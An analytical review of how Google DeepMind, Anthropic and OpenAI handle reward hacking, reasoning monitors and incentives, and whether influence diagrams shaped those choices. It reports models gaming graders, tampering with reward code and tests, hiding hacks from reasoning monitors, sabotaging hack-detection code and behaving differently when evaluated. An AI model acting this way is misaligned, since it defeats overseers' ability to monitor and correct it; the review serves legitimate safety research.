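Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people and automated monitors a chance to notice misbehaviour. Google does not penalise its models for what they write in this reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, illustrated why with a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning.

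Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

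These figures measure different things, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, there would be 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged progress by the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had more than halved, when by this estimate it had grown by about a quarter.

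A diagram makes the mechanism easy to see. Treat the model's whole policy as the decision. Its reasoning then affects its reward in two ways:

policy → reasoning → solution → task score → reward
policy → reasoning → penalty → reward

The upper path rewards reasoning that leads to high-scoring solutions. The lower path gives the model an instrumental control incentive on how its reasoning looks, regardless of what its solution does. Carey pointed out this side effect of penalties.

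A hypothetical example shows when this goes wrong. Suppose the penalty for mentioning a hack is 0.5, and hacking without mentioning it works slightly less well because the model cannot plan the hack in writing.

| Strategy | Task score | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hack and discuss it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hack silently | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

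The penalty changes the best policy from hacking openly to hacking silently, so the developer loses the warning without getting an honest solution. If the hack were so hard without written planning that silent attempts scored only 0.4, honesty would become the best policy and the penalty would work as intended. The argument for the rule therefore depends on how much a model can do without revealing it, which varies between models. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures this did not yet exist.

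If Google doesn't penalise the reasoning, the lower path is removed but the upper one remains. The model can still gain by hacking, and if Google penalises hacks that are visible in the solution, the model can gain by making them harder to recognise there. Like MONA's diagram, this one has no arrow for the spillover that can occur because one network produces both outputs.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The comparison comes close to a proper test of an incentive diagram. However, Google analysed the penalised run afterwards and had not designed it to test a prediction, and the result comes from a small run.

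The rule probably did not come from the accident, since Google had not meant to penalise the reasoning. Shah and Farquhar say the team disagreed with the many researchers who had dismissed written reasoning as too often unfaithful to be useful. The team argued that unfaithful reasoning tends to appear on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it to reach the answer. On a difficult task, the model has to work through the problem in writing, so what it writes should be informative. The team supported this "necessity argument" with experiments on whether models can evade monitors. It also developed a way to analyse when a developer can train on written reasoning without making it much harder to read, so it does not regard all such training as equally dangerous.

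That account cites research on monitoring but none of the papers on influence diagrams. DeepMind also had earlier experimental evidence of the same problem, from the 2020 agents that learned to tamper in ways missed by the detector used to penalise tampering, and the researchers had not derived that experiment from a diagram either. The rule is a real training decision justified by an argument about incentives, but that argument is easy to make without a diagram. The diagrams explain the result well in hindsight, but the published history doesn't show that they shaped the decision.

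### The manipulation threshold

Google's main published rules for releasing frontier models are in its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article on the latest update, dates the first version to May 2024, the second to February 2025 and the third to September 2025. Google published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

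The third version of the Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A Critical Capability Level is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

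The Framework treats manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. Before first releasing a new frontier model externally, Google tests how close it is to each level. If test results or other evidence pass an alert threshold, staff assess the risk and prepare a response. Once a model has reached a level, Google develops safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model externally. Possible safeguards include safety training, monitoring, action against user accounts, fixes for jailbreaks and identity checks. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention removing a reward for influencing users.

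Google's public explanations also focus on measurement. When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the risk of manipulation, a Google DeepMind representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine such studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers recorded each participant's initial attitude to a topic, such as simulated investments or dietary supplements. They then randomly assigned participants to a condition without AI, a model explicitly told to manipulate them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a choice that could reveal a change in behaviour.

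The studies measured how successfully a model changed minds and how often it used manipulative tactics. Models used these tactics most when told to manipulate. They were least effective on health topics, and success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a model's failure to change minds about supplements would not show that it would also fail on investments. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled experiment does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The evaluations became the basis for testing Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation.

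Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the Framework concentrates on outcome harms because it focuses on capabilities. Outcome harms include economic, physical and psychological harm to individuals, and damage to society such as democratic decline. The Gemini 4 Argon report again assesses manipulation as a misuse risk, with its own threat models, capability tests and independent external testing.

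### Why testing a capability differs from removing an incentive

A capability test measures how well a model can do something when prompted to try, while an incentive analysis identifies what training rewards, whether or not the model is good at it. A model can therefore fail a capability test for a behavior that its training rewards, or pass one for a behavior that its training doesn't reward.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking, and users who become lonelier talk more. The diagram then has a path from the chatbot's replies through loneliness to reward. A chatbot that is only slightly persuasive may fall far below the Framework's manipulation level, and the Framework treats releasing a model that reaches no level as an acceptable risk. The chatbot could still make many people slightly lonelier, and further training would reward it for getting better at this.

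If another company trained a very persuasive model with a path-specific objective, so that it got no reward for changing users' beliefs, a fraudster could still instruct it to talk people out of their savings. Because that goal would come from the prompt, the training reward would not protect against it, and proof that training created no incentive to manipulate would contribute little to a safety case about misuse. A capability test would correctly identify the model as dangerous.

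Tests that measure how often a model manipulates when it has not been told to are closer to the concern behind the diagrams. But a test that finds manipulation does not show whether the model learned it from the training reward or from imitating human writing. A developer would need to know which before deciding whether to change the reward or the training examples.

Google's classification also separates problems that the diagrams represent in the same way, as unwanted paths to reward. The Argon report puts manipulation under misuse, but specification gaming and cheating under loss of control. A model that manipulates its users because its training rewarded manipulation does not fit the definition of misuse, since no person is using it to do harm. It would fit better under misalignment.

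Google's release rules for misalignment also begin with capabilities. The second version of the Framework added a section on misalignment, and the nonprofits Apollo Research and Redwood Research advised on it, according to Dragan and colleagues. The rules concern instrumental reasoning, which in practice means a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade basic oversight. Despite the similar name, this differs from an instrumental control incentive, which is a property of a task. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither of the two levels then in force, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents.

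Under version 3.1, Google can still accept the risk from a model whose stealth and situational awareness reach a lower "tracked" level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. Incentive analysis could support that judgement with an argument that training never rewarded such behaviour. So far, the team's published methods for assessing propensities are behavioural. Shah and Farquhar describe tests that give a model realistic opportunities for sabotage, and automated audits followed by investigation of what caused any misbehaviour. These methods have weaknesses that a diagram doesn't share. For example, Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it interpreted the evaluation as a test of strategic ability.

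### How much of Gemini's behaviour comes from reward

The case for analysing rewards also depends on how much reward contributes to the finished model. Google first pretrains Gemini to predict text, then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most of the model's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. To investigate, the team used Gemini's SFT data to fine-tune a model that had only been pretrained.

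The researchers had expected a different result, and they wrote that this one would inform the team's future safety work. This is a published case of evidence affecting research priorities at Google DeepMind, and the evidence favours work on something other than reward. As Carroll and colleagues warned, a diagram of the reward leaves out behaviour learned by imitation. The most direct way to correct such behaviour is to change the examples the model imitates, and the team has published post-training projects on this.

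The researchers do not extend the finding to other companies' models, and they note that later versions of Gemini may differ. Reward hacking also remains a concern despite the finding, because a model can learn most of its safety-relevant habits through imitation and still learn to exploit a flawed test during reinforcement learning. Google still sees this in its own training. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, though it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it.

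### No public evidence and no influence

Google's model cards are unlikely to show whether a method such as MONA was used, because documents of this kind seldom describe how training assigns credit to each action. If a card didn't mention reward tampering, myopic training or path-specific objectives, that would be weak evidence that they played no part in training decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is meant to provide essential information about limitations, safeguards and safety performance, and is fuller than the company's earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to it for the evaluation approach, safety policies and known limitations.

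The Framework is only slightly more informative. It lists safeguards that a response "may include" and refers readers to the chapters on misuse and misalignment in a 2025 paper on the company's approach to AI safety for more detail. Because the reference is to whole chapters, it does not show that Google has adopted any particular method from them.

The July summary is better evidence. Shah and Farquhar set out to describe what had reached production and discussed MONA in the same document, so they had good reason to mention it if Gemini's training used it. They don't, which makes it more likely than not that no released Gemini model had used MONA by mid-2026. One still could have, since they also write that most of the team's work on developing safeguards is unpublished. They don't mention path-specific objectives at all, but this is somewhat weaker evidence that no released model had used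 them, because the paper that proposed them falls outside the two years the summary covers.

Informal influence is harder to assess. Shane Legg, who co-wrote DeepMind's first influence-diagram paper in 2019, leads the company's AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures. Farquhar worked on the diagrams before he helped lead the team's move towards production. Both could have applied the diagrams to decisions about Gemini, but there is no public evidence that either did.

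## The same problems in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents

Anthropic and OpenAI are a useful comparison for Google DeepMind because they train similar models and face the same problems with reward. If they arrived at similar measures without causal influence diagrams, Google DeepMind probably did not need them for those measures either.

### From flattery to reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al.), published by Anthropic in June 2024, tests whether a language model that learns mild reward hacking will go on to tamper with its reward. The researchers trained a model on a sequence of increasingly serious opportunities for reward hacking and kept the last one for testing.

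| Environment | Unintended way to earn reward | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Political sycophancy | Agree with the user's apparent politics | Training |
| Tool-use flattery | Flatter the user in a task that involves tools | Training |
| Rubric modification | Edit a checklist so that unfinished work looks complete | Training |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | Edit the file that determines the score, against instructions | Training |
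| Reward tampering | Rewrite the code that computes the model's own reward | Test only |

After the full sequence, the model rewrote its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward code in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model to behave well in the early environments made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

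Everitt and Hutter's theory of tampering applies directly to the final environment, where a path runs from the model's action through its reward function to its reward. Both models had that path available, but only one ever tampered. The models differed in what they had learned earlier, which a diagram of the final environment leaves out. Neither model had received reward for tampering, so training could not have reinforced it directly. The experiment confirmed that language models can tamper with their reward, but they did so by extending behaviour they had already learned rather than by optimising the reward in the final environment.

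### Hacking in production training

The 2024 environments were artificial. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used real coding environments from the company's own training. They chose environments they knew were hackable and first gave the model information about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or its prompt.

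Once the model learned to reward hack, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes this as the central finding. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

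Three measures helped: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, then removes that instruction when the model is in use. With inoculation prompting, the model in the study still hacked in more than 99% of cases during training, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The usual explanation is that a model rewarded for something its instructions permit is less likely to learn to break rules in general.

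*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the idea on small models trained on example answers. In one experiment, every example was a reward hack, and the training prompt told the model to care only about passing the supplied tests. With two of the four prompts tried, the model later wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. When half the examples were correct solutions, all the prompts had this effect. Instructions unrelated to hacking were much less effective, which suggests that the prompt's meaning matters.

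*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes later studies that complicate that explanation. One attributes part of inoculation prompting's benefit to training with any fixed prompt, and others found that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Still, according to its risk reports, Anthropic used inoculation prompting to train two released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. None of the public evidence shows that MONA or path-specific objectives have been used in released models.

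Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns about other situations from being rewarded, which an influence diagram also does not represent. The extra instruction leaves the path from the model's actions through the flawed tests to its reward unchanged, and hacking earns just as much. An analyst who looked only for paths to cut would have no reason to propose inoculation prompting.

### Decisions to stop, roll back and repair training

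Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a rare public record of a developer changing a training run and giving its reasons. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic resumed from an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments to keep it from learning these habits again.

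By spring the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some faults still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

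Here the alternative to each decision is clear, since Anthropic could have kept the three days of training or left the environments running. It based its decisions on behaviour it had observed, and did not use influence diagrams in its account. A diagram of the honesty reward could have shown one path through honest answers and another through disclaimers, but only someone who had already thought of disclaimers would have drawn the second path.

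The company also reasons about incentives when it designs safeguards. It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape them. It modified that classifier "to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". An influence diagram would support this precaution, but a developer could easily think of it without one.

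To estimate what its checks had prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had hacked the reward or reviewers had found that they could. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to attack simulated outside systems to get an answer key. The starting model never carried out unauthorised attacks. The trained model looked aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour would not earn a high reward, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task at hand.

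That pattern fits the incentive theory better than the 2024 result does. The model misbehaved where misbehaviour was likely to be rewarded and mostly behaved well elsewhere, as an agent optimising its score would. But the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### Safety cases that measure incentives

In November 2024, Anthropic also published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by Roger Grosse. In Anthropic's safety policy, ASL-4 is a level for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. The sketches are hypothetical examples, not company policy. One relies on reading a model's internal activity, another on restricting and monitoring a model that might be hostile, and the third on "incentives analysis".

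That third sketch addresses whether training rewards strategic deception. The model writes its reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from the reward model. According to an unofficial summary of Grosse's sketches, researchers then compare the average reward for deceptive and non-deceptive samples, and check whether deception becomes more common during training. If, to use invented numbers, samples with deceptive reasoning averaged a reward of 0.6 and the others 0.7, training would tend to discourage deception on those tasks.

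This calculation doesn't require a graph, and it indicates an incentive's direction and size, which the graphical criterion cannot. But it covers only the tasks and behaviour that the researchers sampled. A model might deceive without writing down its plan, and the researchers would then count its answer as honest. Grosse concluded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds" in dealing with the risk of sabotage.

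In its first full safety case of this kind, a pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk. The argument rested instead on three claims about the model, which were that it was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Bowman (2025) says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and information from hundreds of people, and that working with real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

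In the report, Anthropic describes reward hacking as probably one of the most difficult and subtle sources of misalignment to address in models as capable as Opus 4. Anthropic had reduced hacking in coding tasks but needed to know whether the model had merely learned to hide it. It measured how often a classifier flagged hacking when given only the model's reasoning and code comments, and how often when given everything. If the model had started hiding more of its hacking, the first rate would have fallen relative to the second. The two rates moved together, which suggests the model was not hiding more of it.

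A later investigation used the other measurement in Grosse's sketch. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common during training. Anthropic took this as a sign that its environments do not directly incentivise biased reasoning. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because the reasoning could have become more common in some environments and less common in others without raising the overall rate.

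### OpenAI's work on monitors and graders

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found a reasoning model hacking its reward in coding environments and used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to detect the hacking. On two widespread hacks, the monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it could read only the model's actions.

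Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the training reward. Light optimisation pressure from this reward helped somewhat, but under strong pressure the model kept hacking and stopped revealing its intent, so the monitor became much less useful. They advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to written reasoning, and acknowledged that developers may then have to accept a model that is less capable or whose reasoning is less well behaved. They called this drawback a monitorability tax.

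Google reported this same failure in October 2026 after its accidental penalty, and OpenAI had described it about a year and a half earlier. Anthropic had also changed its practice by then. According to its pilot report, some training pressure probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. The company moved away from such pressure in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on reading what models write. It later found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on written reasoning, and it added technical safeguards during the April 2026 freeze.

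OpenAI's study of reward-seeking with Apollo Research comes closer to the formal definitions without using a diagram. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define reward-seeking as the causal sensitivity of a model's behaviour to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They train one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers a certain feature and the developer opposes it, and another copy to believe the reverse. The measure is

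grader gap = rate of the feature in the first copy − rate in the second.

For example, if the first copy uses a certain coding style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

This is close to asking whether a policy responds to a variable, which is the first half of the definition of a response incentive. The second half, that every optimal policy must respond, is about the task rather than the trained model, and Højmark and colleagues don't need it. They applied the method to honesty as well as coding style. In one test, OpenAI's o3 could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more late in reinforcement learning than they had earlier. Their article cites Anthropic's two studies of reward hacking on the danger that such a model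 will only appear aligned. It does not cite the work on influence diagrams.

### What recent system cards report

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, now cover reward hacking in some detail, mostly by describing what models did and how often. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two hacks that Anthropic had not seen in earlier models. The model was asked to speed up some training code, and it moved the computation outside the part that was timed. It also found the grader's test data while building a forecasting model and trained on that data. The first hack would count as input tampering in Everitt and Hutter's terms, because the scoring rule stayed the same but received a false measurement.

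Other cards report signs that a model is thinking about its grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 says that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 says that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit an environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

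OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes reasoning about grading or monitoring from "oversight gaming", in which a model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of a test result. OpenAI attributes improvements in the model's alignment to changes ranging from the mix of its pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, but the card's overview does not say how the grading changed. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor models' reasoning a core goal of its research, yet the card reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence for this comes mostly from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection.

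### How far the comparison can be trusted

The three companies overlap most clearly in restricting the penalising of written reasoning. OpenAI supported the restriction with a training experiment, Anthropic with its need to monitor its models, and Google with research on monitoring and later with its own accident. None of these arguments depends on an influence diagram, so the diagrams were probably not necessary for the rule, though they could have helped someone at Google see the problem sooner or explain it to colleagues.

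The comparison is less informative about methods more specific to the diagrams. Anthropic and OpenAI repaired environments, changed prompts, adjusted grading and monitored their models. None of these measures trains a model to ignore its effect on a chosen variable, as a path-specific objective does, or withholds credit for later rewards, as MONA does. If either company adopted such a method, a link to the diagrams would be more plausible, although approval-based training has an independent history going back to 2014.

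Similar vocabulary is poor evidence of a link to influence diagrams. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses the term "incentives" argument and credits it to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety, but its argument is about AI systems that debate each other. The argument is that training comes close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that systems at such an equilibrium rarely make mistakes, that the error rate stays low in use, and that so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. Like the theorems about influence diagrams, this argument assumes that training gets near an optimum, but that assumption is common in game theory and reinforcement learning and could have come from either field.

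Much of the overlap may instead come from older work that all three companies know. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose authors included researchers at Google and OpenAI, appeared three years before DeepMind's first paper on influence diagrams. It made reward hacking one of its five main problems, discussed agents that take control of their reward, and suggested penalising an agent for planning to replace its reward function. Two of its authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic.

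The companies are also not independent of each other, because researchers move between them. At DeepMind, Jan Leike, Jonathan Uesato and Vladimir Mikulik wrote an article on specification gaming with Everitt and Legg, which Çağatan and Zhao cite. All three later co-wrote Anthropic's November 2025 study, and Leike also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), on training Claude to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Elizabeth Barnes, who co-wrote DeepMind's first influence-diagram paper, later founded METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report.

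Any of them could have brought ideas from the diagrams without citing them, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't reliably show what developers would have done if the diagrams had never existed. Uesato has the most direct connection to research on tampering, since he led DeepMind's 2020 experiments on decoupled approval before working on Anthropic's study, but those experiments didn't come from a diagram either.
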